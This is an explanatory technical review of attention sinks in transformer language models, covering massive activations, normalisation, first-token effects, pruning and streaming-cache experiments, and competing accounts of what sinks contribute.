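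Choosing heads by their attention weights also picks out some that matter. Park and colleagues found a first-token sink in about 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1-8B, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 8.6% of that model's heads by this criterion before accuracy dropped by more than a point. The sink rate's threshold explains part of the gap, because a head that barely passes it still gives most of its attention to the text. A head that is dormant on average can also be active on the few tokens that decide the answer.

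*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* is more favourable to the no-op idea. It tested three models by removing one head at a time. Removing heads with high [BOS] scores had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, whereas removing low-scoring heads sometimes lowered it. Llama-3.1-8B was a partial exception, because accuracy sometimes fell when a head was removed from early layers with high [BOS] scores. Removing one head is a weak test in a model with 1,024 heads, because the others can often make up for the loss.

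The study also permanently removed many heads at once, starting with those with the highest [BOS] scores. It measured accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads removed | Average accuracy, before and after | Perplexity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
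| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 0.648 → 0.641 | 10.2 → 11.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 0.649 → 0.643 | 17.3 → 19.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 0.716 → 0.694 | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 0.673 → 0.631 | 7.7 → 20.6 |

Accuracy fell by less than one point in the two models that lost an eighth of their heads. Llama-3.1-8B lost a quarter of its heads, and its perplexity nearly tripled. Its MMLU score dropped from 0.653 to 0.524, a larger fall than in its average over eight tests. At the same pruning ratio, a method that chooses what to remove by the size of weights and activations did worse on the multiple-choice tests but raised perplexity only to 10.8. A method that uses the size of the weights alone raised it to 315. Removing the heads with the strongest sinks clearly damaged this model, though it was far from the worst choice for predicting ordinary text.

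Guo and colleagues' result suggests one reason. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* ranked the heads on exam questions and then removed the same heads for every kind of text, though some of them may be active on some of that text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads again for each input, so they could zero a head on one question and keep it on the next. Another possible reason is that many small contributions add up, including the short vectors that the heads take from the sink. Neither study separates these two explanations.

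A similar caution applies to models that process sound and video as well as text. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that removing some sink heads clearly improved these models, while removing others with similar sink scores clearly harmed them.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, defines a sink partly by the mismatch between its large attention weight and its limited contribution, so the no-op idea is partly true of every sink by definition. But the survey's formula for finding sinks uses only attention weights, so it can't check whether the contribution is small. The measurements in BERT, LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral support the claim that sinks contribute far less than you would expect from their weights, and the toy task and the Llama 2 head show that a head can use a sink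 to do very little on some inputs. These results don't justify treating every head with a dark [BOS] column as idle, and the removal experiments, especially the one on Llama-3.1-8B, are evidence against doing so.

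## How does a token become a sink inside the network?

In most GPT-style models, the first token becomes a sink within the first few layers. The causal mask makes it attend only to itself, so its vector depends on no other token. An early feed-forward layer then makes a few coordinates of that vector thousands of times larger than the rest. Before each later head computes its keys, a normalisation step shrinks the other coordinates to almost nothing, so the head gets nearly the same key for the first token in every text. In many heads, most queries point towards that key. Researchers have altered these steps one at a time and found that models can form sinks without some of them.

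### Massive activations

In the middle layers of Llama 2-7B, a typical coordinate of a token's residual-stream vector has a magnitude of about 0.2. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that the two largest values there average 2,557 and −1,507 over 100 texts and always occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533. They call such values massive activations, with a working definition of a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

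The values hardly depend on the text. Their standard deviation across texts is about 5.5% of their mean, and fixing them at that mean leaves the model's accuracy almost unchanged. They appear suddenly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32.

In every model that Sun, Chen and colleagues describe, the first token has massive activations. In Llama 2-13B and GPT-2, no other token has them. In Llama 2-7B, the first period or line break in the text has them too, and attention from layer 3 onwards goes mostly to these two tokens. Mixtral-8x7B also has them on other punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of".

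Gu and colleagues credit Cancedda's *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) with tracing the first token's long vector in Llama 2 to early feed-forward layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out what those layers compute. A feed-forward layer in a Llama model takes a token's normalised vector $\tilde{x}$ and returns

$$F(\tilde{x}) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,\tilde{x}) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,\tilde{x})\right)$$

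where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost as they are and pushes large negative ones towards zero. For the tokens that get massive activations, SiLU changes almost nothing, so the layer in effect multiplies two linear functions of $\tilde{x}$. Each output coordinate is then a quadratic function of the input.

In most coordinates this function is unremarkable. In the few that become massive, $W_{\text{down}}$ has abnormally large entries, and the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that feed them are nearly parallel, so the product is close to a square. For such a coordinate $k$, the output is approximately

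$$F(\tilde{x})_k \approx \lambda_k \,(s \cdot \tilde{x})^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is a very large number and $s$ is a direction of length 1. The output is large only when $\tilde{x}$ points along $s$. Because of the square, a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5 gets 100 times the output of a token whose cosine is 0.05. The massive coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become large together and keep a fixed ratio to one another. No later layer adds anything comparable until, near the end of the network, one or a few layers add roughly the same values with the opposite sign and cancel them.

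For the first token, the attention layers before this point always do the same thing. Its one weight is 1, so each head adds $W_O W_V \tilde{x}_1$, and a whole attention layer with heads $h$ reduces to one fixed matrix:

$$\Big(\sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\Big)\,\tilde{x}_1$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that this matrix pushes whatever token comes first towards $s$. They tested every token in the vocabulary at the start of the input in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, more than 98% of tokens got massive activations there, but they rarely did later in the text. In Llama 3-8B, 300 of 128,256 tokens did not get massive activations in first position. Across the models, most of these exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text, and their embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values.

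Periods and line breaks later in the text can get massive activations in a similar way. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, such a token's vector is unusually long after the first normalisation steps, so several early heads direct most of the token's attention to itself. The token then resembles a first token, and the same fixed matrices move it towards $s$. This account covers only GPT-style models. BERT has no causal mask to isolate a token, so the account doesn't explain how [SEP] becomes a sink there.

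### Normalisation and the key

A transformer normalises vectors to keep their size under control. The original form, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales each coordinate by a learned factor. Llama models use a simpler form called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction:

$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x}{r(x)} \odot g, \qquad r(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

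Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $g$ holds the learned factors, which the examples below omit. These models use pre-norm, meaning that each head works on a normalised copy of the token's vector while the residual stream keeps the original.

Suppose the first token's vector has 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 2-7B, with massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507 and a magnitude of 0.5 everywhere else. Then $r(x)$ is about 46, so normalisation reduces the two massive coordinates to about 55 and −32 and the other 4,094 to a magnitude of about 0.01. In an ordinary vector with a magnitude of 0.5 in every coordinate, $r(x)$ is 0.5, and each coordinate becomes 1 or −1. The two massive coordinates therefore dominate the first token's normalised vector, and whatever the other coordinates held about the token's meaning is about 90 times smaller than in the ordinary vector.

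Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked this in Llama 2-7B by comparing the vectors of different tokens that get massive activations. The vectors differ before the feed-forward layer that creates these activations, but their cosine similarity is close to 1 after it.

The vector's large size also keeps its direction stable. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* shows that adding a small vector $\delta$ to $x$ changes the normalised vector by about $\delta_\perp / r(x)$, where $\delta_\perp$ is the part of $\delta$ perpendicular to $x$. The paper uses this to explain why training updates barely disturb the first token's direction, but the same formula applies to what each later layer adds to the residual stream. With $r(x)$ at 46 instead of 0.5, the same-sized addition turns the vector about a hundredth as much.

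A head's key for the first token is $W_K$ times this normalised vector. Because only a few coordinates matter, the key is approximately a weighted sum of the few columns of $W_K$ that correspond to them:

$$k_1 \approx \sum_{c \in C} \tilde{x}_{1,c}\, W_K e_c$$

where $C$ is the set of massive coordinates and $W_K e_c$ is column $c$ of the matrix. Sun, Canziani and colleagues find that such keys usually vary in only one or two dimensions, although a head's keys can have 128. A head can therefore learn queries that match this key and count on finding it in the same place on every text.

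The key itself is short. Gu and colleagues separated the two factors in LLaMA3-8B by writing the dot product as

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \lVert q_i \rVert \, \lVert k_j \rVert \cos(q_i, k_j)$$

The first token's key is much shorter than the average key of the other tokens, but its score is high because its cosine with the queries is much larger. For example, suppose a head has 64-component keys and a query of length 10. A sink key of length 4 at a cosine of 0.6 scores $10 \times 4 \times 0.6 / 8 = 3$, while an ordinary key of length 10 at a cosine of 0.05 scores 0.63. The difference of about 2.4 gives the sink roughly 11 times the weight of the ordinary token.

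A sink's score only has to be high relative to the other tokens' scores. When Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the scores over all heads in a layer, the scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive, while many of those between ordinary tokens were negative. After the softmax, that difference is enough to give the sinks most of the attention.

Not every head uses the sink, even though all the heads in a layer get the same normalised vector. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of one head with a strong sink and one without. The queries lay closer to the sink's key than to the other keys in the head with a strong sink, but were about equally far from both in the other head. These two-dimensional plots distort distances, so the comparison is only an illustration.

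Better evidence comes from training models with different head sizes. If a sink needs a direction of its own among the keys, it should form less easily in heads with few components. With the total number of components fixed at 4,096, a model with 512 heads of 8 components had a sink rate of 11%, and a model with 16 heads of 256 components had a rate of 52%.

### Repeated tokens

If a sink depends on the first token having a different vector from all the others, then making all the vectors equal should remove it. Gu and colleagues' test makes them equal by repeating one token 64 times in models that use rotary position encoding (RoPE), as most recent open models do. RoPE rotates each query and key by an amount that depends on its position, so that the score depends on how far apart the two tokens are. It adds nothing to the token's vector, so the repeated tokens all have the same one.

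In such a model, the repeated tokens all start with the same vector and therefore have the same value $v$ in a given head. Every token's output is a weighted average of copies of $v$, which is $v$ whatever the weights are. All the tokens therefore leave the layer with identical vectors, and Gu and colleagues extend this proof through every layer. Each token then has the same massive activations as the first, so no token has a distinctive key and the attention spreads out. If the model had no position encoding, the token at position $t$ would give a weight of exactly $1/t$ to itself and to each earlier token. With RoPE the weights are uneven, but each still has an upper limit that falls towards zero as the text gets longer.

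This explains the 0% sink rate in the Mistral and LLaMA models. The same test gave GPT2-XL a rate of 62%. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding before the first layer, so 64 copies of a word start out as 64 different vectors.

In GPT2-XL, the sink moves with the first position's vector. When Gu and colleagues replaced that vector with the one for position 5, the first token's sink rate dropped from 62% to 0.2%. With vectors from positions 10 to 25, it fell to between 2% and 11%. When they swapped the vectors of positions 1 and 5, 58% of heads had a sink on the fifth token and 1.4% on the first.

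The causal mask may still matter to GPT-2 on ordinary text. In this experiment, every token is the same word, so averaging over earlier tokens changes little. The mask therefore barely distinguishes the first token, which can attend only to itself, from the rest, leaving the position vector to make the difference.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* extends the test by inserting one different token into the repeated text. In Llama-3.2-3B, all positions have massive activations when every token is the same. With a different token at position 3, the tokens at positions 1 and 2 still have them, but the tokens after position 3 don't, because the heads now mix two kinds of value there. The paper argues that the key condition is that a token's attention output contains only one value, which it calls "Value-non-mixing". Two other models gave consistent results. In Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-1B,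 the effect was weaker on average and depended on which tokens the researchers chose.

### What marks the first position

On ordinary text, the first token could stand out because it is [BOS], because of how the model encodes its position, or because it attends only to itself. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* tests these possibilities separately.

When [BOS] was moved to position 16 in Llama-2-7B, 76% of heads had a sink there, but 92% still had one at the first position, which now held an ordinary word. (A head counts at both positions if its average attention to each exceeds 0.3.) So either [BOS] or the first position can attract a sink without the other.

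The experiments testing the other two possibilities left out [BOS]. One gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. In the other, the token at position 16 was forced to attend only to itself in every layer. The table gives sink rates in percent.

| Model | Position 1, unchanged | Position 1, key rotated as if later | Position 16, unchanged | Position 16, forced to attend to itself |
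|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.1 | 92.7 | 0.7 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92.2 | 91.3 | 0.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 0.0 | 50.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 73.4 | 75.5 | 0.0 | 47.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.4 | 15.3 | 3.7 | 15.1 |

Changing the rotation makes almost no difference, except in Mistral, where the rate rises. Forcing a token in the middle of the text to attend to itself makes it a sink in roughly half or more of the heads in four models and gives it massive activations. The researchers changed only that token's own row of weights, and the other tokens' attention moved to it as a result.

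These results count against the explanation in a talk by Ruscio (2025), who argued that position encoding determines which token becomes the sink. Standard RoPE doesn't rotate the first token, which makes it a unique and stable reference point. The experiment doesn't fully rule this out, because it didn't change the rotation of the queries. But Gu and colleagues also trained small models with six ways of handling position, including none at all, and sinks formed in all of them.

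A later paper by the same researcher, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026), also gives the causal mask a larger role, though its subject is absolute position in general. It gives two reasons why attention patterns can depend on absolute position even though RoPE encodes only distances. The mask makes the number of terms in the softmax's denominator depend on the attending token's position, and the first token's vector develops through the layers without input from any other token.

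*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) also starts from the averaging of values, which it says gives the first token's attention output a different variance from the others. A few "super neurons" in the feed-forward layers then amplify the difference. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* summarises that paper's experiments as showing that any token becomes a sink if it is prevented from attending to earlier ones. Artificially raising the variance of a token's attention output has the same effect, but simply making its vector longer does not.

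*What Makes Position Zero Special?* describes the process as a circuit that occupies the first two layers, and it gives a simple model of why the averaging matters. Suppose that all values have length 1 and share a common component of size $\alpha$ along one direction, while the rest of each value points in a random direction. If a token gives weights $p_i$ to the tokens it can attend to, the expected squared length of the sum is

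$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The first token has a single weight of 1, so its result is 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a token that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens gets 0.26, because the random parts mostly cancel. Measured lengths also fall, but by less. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has length 0.87 at the first position, 0.66 eight tokens later and 0.59 at 64 tokens.

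The paper regards this difference in length as the signal that the feed-forward layers amplify, but that is doubtful as a complete explanation. It reports lengths of 1.04 for the first token and 1.03 for the next in Llama-3.2-1B, and a feed-forward layer could hardly use a 1% difference to tell them apart. The output's direction is a better candidate. The paper finds that the first token's vector points in a fairly stable direction after the first layer. By the end of the second layer, its cosine similarity across different texts is close to 1, even without [BOS].

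[BOS] seems to matter mainly before this process finishes. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it lowers the sink rate from 93.7% to 89.4% across all layers, but only from 95.4% to 95.3% from the third layer on.

In Mistral-7B-v0.3, however, removing [BOS] cuts the rate from 87% to 2%. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* attributes this to the model's limited attention window. Over a long training text, the first token would fall out of range, so the model would learn to rely on the embedding of [BOS] instead. The paper doesn't test this by training such a model. Gu and colleagues trained small models with windowed attention, and these formed a sink on the first token without [BOS] if the window was large enough. A limited window therefore doesn't always prevent such a sink, though it may still be part of the explanation for Mistral.

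### Sinks without massive activations

In pretrained models, massive activations and sinks usually occur on the same tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether a sink needs massive activations by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, and changing one part of the design at a time. The table gives each model's largest activation, sink rate, and perplexity (lower is better).

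| Design | Largest activation | Sink rate (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama design (pre-norm) | 3,818 | 46.0 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and feed-forward layer | 520 | 44.7 | 9.8 |
| The same, but normalising inputs only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0 | 10.0 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0 | 10.0 |
| A single matrix as the feed-forward layer | 688 | 58.9 | 12.5 |
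| Attention layers in place of feed-forward layers | 637 | 73.9 | 10.8 |

The extra normalisation limits what any one layer can add to the residual stream, so no layer can produce a value in the thousands. The largest activation falls by a factor of 7, but the sink rate hardly changes. The bounded function acts on each coordinate separately, so one huge coordinate can't shrink the others as it does under RMSNorm. The model with this function still has a higher sink rate than the standard one. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks occur together largely because of the pre-norm design.

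Under Sun, Chen and colleagues' definition, only the model with a maximum of 92 certainly has no massive activations, since a value of 153 or 520 could still qualify if the median were small enough. That model has a sink rate of 42%, so the conclusion holds even if we count only that model. The last two rows also show that the quadratic feed-forward layer isn't essential, though without it the activations build up over several layers and stay smaller.

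Gu and colleagues had already seen a similar separation in small models with an extra learned key, which had sinks on that key but no massive activations. No token in the text had to become distinctive, because the head had a fixed key to attend to.

Massive activations can also occur with few sinks. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096, its largest activation reached 38,470, ten times the standard model's, while its sink rate fell to 13%.

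These experiments test what a model can learn when trained from scratch, and they don't imply that a finished Llama model could do without its massive activations. They also don't fully explain how the first token remains the sink in the model with the bounded function. Its key must still differ from the others in a way that queries can match. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute this to "alternative strategies" but do not identify them.

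## If sinks contribute little, why does removing them break the model?

Two groups of researchers removed the sinks from trained models in different ways, and in both cases most of the models could no longer predict text. This is surprising because the first token's value vector is short, so a head that attends mostly to that token adds little to the residual stream.

### Dropping the first tokens

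While generating text, a GPT-style model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the text, so a chatbot that runs all day would eventually run out of memory. Window attention limits this growth by keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that window attention works until the text outgrows the window, when the first tokens drop out of the cache and perplexity jumps.

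"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" tested Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book with a 1,024-token cache. Perplexity was 5,158 when the cache held the 1,024 most recent tokens, and 5.40 when it held the book's first four tokens and the 1,020 most recent ones. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so the meaning of those tokens hardly matters.

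The damage varies a lot between models. The next table gives perplexities on 400,000 tokens of books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others.

| Model | Recent tokens only | First token kept | First four tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,360 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 |

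Keeping one token is enough for three of the models, but Llama-2-7B improves further with four. Xiao and colleagues attribute this difference to Llama-2-7B's training data. Its developers added [BOS] to each paragraph before cutting the text into training sequences, so most sequences began with an arbitrary token and the model learned to use several early tokens as sinks.

It's less clear why Falcon and Pythia lose so little. In a larger Falcon model, punctuation marks and some common words also have massive activations, so a window of recent text might still contain a sink. But Llama-2-70B has them on such tokens too, and window attention still breaks it. When Xiao and colleagues gave its chat version a long stream of easy science questions, accuracy was 0.12% with window attention, compared with 91.3% when they asked the questions one at a time. Keeping the first four tokens raised it to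 91.4%.

Xiao and colleagues also tested a slower method, which discards the cache and recomputes the keys and values of the most recent tokens at every step. It can't use the start of the text either, but it works well. Recomputing makes the oldest token in the window a first token, which attends only to itself and so becomes a sink. In plain window attention, the oldest token keeps the key and value it had as an ordinary word in the middle of the text. So the model needs a token that was processed first, but it doesn't matter much which one.

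### Setting the massive activations to zero

Sun, Chen and colleagues left all the tokens in place and changed a handful of numbers. In LLaMA2-7B, they set the massive activations, at most four per text, to zero in the output of layer 2, where they first appear. The rest of the computation continued as usual. In LLaMA2-13B, they did the same after layer 4. In a second version of the experiment, they replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 texts from a different collection. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

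| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B, perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy (%) | LLaMA2-13B, perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95 | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75 | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94 | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Three of the tests have two options per question and the other two mostly have four, so guessing would score about 40% on average. With the massive activations set to zero, both models scored no better than guessing. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did not hurt their performance.

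The model therefore needs the massive activations to be present, but it doesn't need the small differences in their size between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the activations work like bias terms, the constants that a network adds to a sum regardless of its input.

### What the two experiments have in common

Both results could occur even if the sink's value were exactly zero, because a sink that takes a share $s$ of a token's attention also holds down the weights of all the others. Without the sink, each of those weights grows by a factor of

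$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Removing a sink with a weight of 0.80 multiplies the remaining weights by 5, and removing one with a weight of 0.99 multiplies them by 100. A head that added almost nothing for this token now adds a full-sized vector made from irrelevant words. If hundreds of heads do this at once, the later layers receive inputs unlike any they saw in training. Xiao and colleagues give the same explanation for the failure of window attention, which removes a large part of the softmax's denominator.

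Setting the massive activations to zero has a similar effect. Without the two huge coordinates, the first token loses its distinctive key, and normalisation no longer shrinks the rest of its vector, so it behaves like an ordinary token with an ordinary value vector. Setting the activations to their mean preserves the key and therefore all the attention weights.

To see what the experiments leave open, write the head's output for token $i$ as

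$$o_i = s\,c + (1-s)\,r_i$$

where $c$ is the sink's value vector after the output matrix, and $r_i$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' vectors. Without the sink the output is $r_i$, so it changes by $s(r_i - c)$. This can be large whether or not $c$ is zero. Finding out what $c$ does requires changing it while keeping $s$ fixed, which neither experiment did.

### Nearly nothing

The simplest account of $c$ is that it is close to zero and has no function. The evidence is mainly that value vectors at the first position are short. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) adds an argument about why training would produce them. A head can produce an output near zero in two ways. It can put all its weight on one token, whose value must then be close to zero, or it can spread the weight over several tokens whose values cancel out. In the training runs the paper describes, models always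 arrived at the first solution.

*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) found that in a standard model with 124 million parameters, the first token's value vector was on average 0.42 times as long as those at later positions. In a model of the same size where each head had a separate outlet for spare attention, the ratio was 0.99. So the first token's value vector seems to be short because heads use that token as a sink.

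A ratio of 0.42 is still some way from zero, though, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) tested whether the remainder matters in *Contribution Weights*. In Llama-3.1-8B, they multiplied the first token's value vector by a factor between 0 and 1 in layers 2 to 30, leaving its key unchanged, and measured perplexity on 128 web documents of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the factor fell towards zero, whereas it would have stayed the same if $c$ had no effect. This is strong evidence that the sink's value matters, at least for the first token in this model.

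Removing $c$ could break the model even if $c$ does nothing useful. The later layers were trained on inputs in which dormant heads contribute $c$, so they may have adjusted to it, even though the model could have learned to do without it.

### A constant

Sun, Chen and colleagues propose that the sink adds roughly the same vector everywhere. They tested this by splitting the attention output of token $i$ into two sums:

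$$\sum_{j \in C} \alpha_{ij} v_j \;+\; \sum_{j \notin C} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $C$ is the set of tokens with massive activations. For the input "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", LLaMA2-7B has two such tokens, "Summer" and the first period. The first sum was almost identical for all the tokens that attend to these two. They then repeated the test with four other short inputs, which began with different words, in layers 3, 15 and 30. Within each layer, the first sum was strikingly similar across the inputs.

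This constancy comes from the massive activations, which make the normalised vectors of very different first words almost the same. Sun, Chen and colleagues left [BOS] out of these inputs. If they had included it at the front, part of the result would follow from the causal mask, since [BOS] would have the same vector in every text.

The account also covers one kind of later sink, the first period or line break, which in some models seems to substitute for the first token. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has its massive activation on the first period when the text has no [BOS], but on [BOS] when the text starts with it. So the model probably doesn't use the period to store anything about the sentence before it.

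"Constant" is a slight exaggeration, because the sink adds $s\,c$, a fixed vector in varying amounts. The amount changes little where a head stays dormant, but some heads switch. Guo and colleagues found that head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B is dormant on Wikipedia text and active on code, so it adds nearly all of $c$ on Wikipedia text and much less on code. The five test inputs couldn't reveal such a switch because they were short and in plain English.

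The most direct test of whether sinks act as a constant comes from image models. Some vision transformers have extra learned tokens called registers, which take up attention that would otherwise go to uninformative image patches. Their designers suggested that registers collect information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues removed any image-specific information from the registers by replacing each register vector, after every layer, with its average over 10,000 training images. In four models of different sizes, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. This is a stronger test than the one on LLaMA2 because it fixes the whole vector in all layers. However, registers are added on purpose, so the result may not carry over to a first word that doubles as a sink.

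In their survey, Su and colleagues treat "no-op" and "implicit attention bias" as separate theories, but in the formula the two differ only in whether $c$ is zero. Perplexity rose when Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the sink's value, which fits a nonzero $c$ better than zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit extra key and value in every head. It had no massive activations and predicted text as well as the ordinary version, which suggests that heads need a constant, but that it doesn't have to be stored on a word.

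*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) seems to conflict with the idea that a model should keep the constant. It confirms that a token with massive activations has a very consistent vector across layers and inputs, but regards this as excessive rigidity. It describes an intervention that loosens the consistency and reports better performance on several tasks. The results are compatible if the model depends on having a sink but the particular vector that training settled on is not the best one. Setting the massive activations to their mean shows only that the model doesn't use their natural variation, so some other variation could still help.

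### Cancelling the drift from small weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone also propose a purpose for the direction of $c$. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the value vectors of two ordinary tokens averages about 0.2, so they lean slightly in a common direction, while the first token's value vector leans slightly away from the others, with a cosine of about −0.2. Mudarisov and colleagues found the same negative sign in five models, although the common direction of ordinary tokens is weak in the Llama and Mistral models (median cosine about 0.1) and stronger in Gemma (about 0.4).

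They hypothesize that sinks cancel a drift caused by the many tiny weights that the softmax can't reduce to zero. Suppose a head finds nothing relevant and spreads its remaining attention over hundreds of tokens. The parts of their values that point in different directions mostly cancel out, but the parts along the common direction add up. The head would then push every token's vector a little in that direction. A sink whose value points the opposite way would cancel this push.

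A short sink vector could plausibly cancel most of the drift. Suppose the ordinary vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another. The average of many such vectors has a length of about 0.45, the square root of 0.2. If the sink takes 0.80 of the attention, the ordinary vectors contribute 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09 along their common direction. A sink vector of length 0.2, with a cosine of −0.2 to each of them, contributes about −0.07 in that direction, which cancels most of the drift. A sink vector of length 0.05 would contribute only about −0.02.

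One of Cunningham and Muça Cirone's three pieces of evidence is that perplexity rises when they shrink the sink's value. Perplexity would also rise if $c$ were a constant that the later layers had adjusted to.

Another is a comparison of head outputs with and without the sink's value. They drew a cone around the average direction of the ordinary values, wide enough to contain 90% of them. With the sink intact, the short outputs lay outside the cone, at right angles to the average direction or slightly opposed to it. When they set the sink's value to zero, these outputs all moved into the cone. But this is nearly inevitable, because without the sink's value each output is a weighted sum of ordinary values and will usually point roughly where they do. The comparison confirms the geometry but doesn't show that the model benefits from it.

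The last piece of evidence is about the length of the output. From the formula for $o_i$ above,

$$\lVert o_i \rVert^2 = s^2 \lVert c \rVert^2 + 2s(1-s)\, c \cdot r_i + (1-s)^2 \lVert r_i \rVert^2$$

If the sink were a simple off-switch, the output would be shortest when $s$ is 1. In the head that Cunningham and Muça Cirone plot, it is shortest at a smaller $s$, and they take this as a sign that the sink opposes the other tokens. Treating $c \cdot r_i$ and the length of $r_i$ as fixed for the head, the minimum is at

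$$s^{*} = \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2 - c \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2 - 2\,c \cdot r + \lVert c \rVert^2}$$

This weight is below 1 whenever $c \cdot r$ is smaller than $\lVert c \rVert^2$, which includes the case where the sink's vector is at right angles to the average of the others. In the example, the output is shortest at a sink weight of 0.75, where its length is 0.14, compared with 0.20 when the sink takes all the attention. If the two vectors were at right angles instead, the output would be shortest at a weight of 0.83, with a length of 0.18. Opposition between the vectors therefore shortens the output, but a minimum at a weight below 1 doesn't prove that they are opposed.

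A better test would remove only the part of $c$ that lies along the common direction. If drift is the problem, perplexity should rise about as much as when the whole value is missing. If removing only the other part raises perplexity just as much, the model has probably just adapted to the constant. All of this evidence concerns the first token, so it doesn't directly apply to sinks at later punctuation.

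### Tags for groups of tokens

In the third account, sinks actively help organise the text. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a mechanism called "catch, tag, release", after the way biologists track fish. A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens. Each of them then receives mostly the sink's value, so the head adds nearly the same vector, the tag, to all of them. The tokens carry the tag in the residual stream, where later heads can use it to pick them out.

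They use a small task to show how this could work. The input is a list of numbers containing [SEP], and the model has to average the numbers after it. For the list 4, 7, [SEP], 2, 6, the answer is 4. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$, and [SEP] starts as $(0, -100)$. The first attention layer uses these vectors directly as queries and keys, so the score of 6 with [SEP] is 6 × 0 + (−1) × (−100) = 100. Its scores with 7 and with itself are only 43 and 37. After the softmax, 2 and 6 give practically all their attention to [SEP]. The causal mask prevents 4 and 7 from attending to [SEP], which comes after them.

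The value matrix discards the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second, so [SEP] passes on $(0, 100)$. The numbers after it become $(2, 99)$ and $(6, 99)$, while 4 and 7 become $(4, 0)$ and $(7, 0)$. [SEP] attends to itself and ends up at $(0, 0)$. In the second layer, the last token scores the others by their second coordinate, so it splits its attention equally between 2 and 6. The head then returns the average of their first coordinates.

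Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with these particular matrices solves the task as the tag grows without limit. They say this proves that tasks like this one require the mechanism, but the theorem does not rule out other solutions. The NeurIPS version of the paper, *Attention Sinks*, more cautiously states that the mechanism can solve the problem and that it emerges when a model is trained on it.

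The sink in this example also has a value of length 100, while the values of the numbers have length 1. A first token in a Llama model is the opposite, with a value close to zero. A tag has to be large enough for later layers to detect, so it can't come from a sink with a value that small. Zhang and colleagues avoid this conflict by suggesting that tagging explains only the sinks at later positions, which vary with the text, and that the earlier accounts, a bias or an off-switch, are right about the first token.

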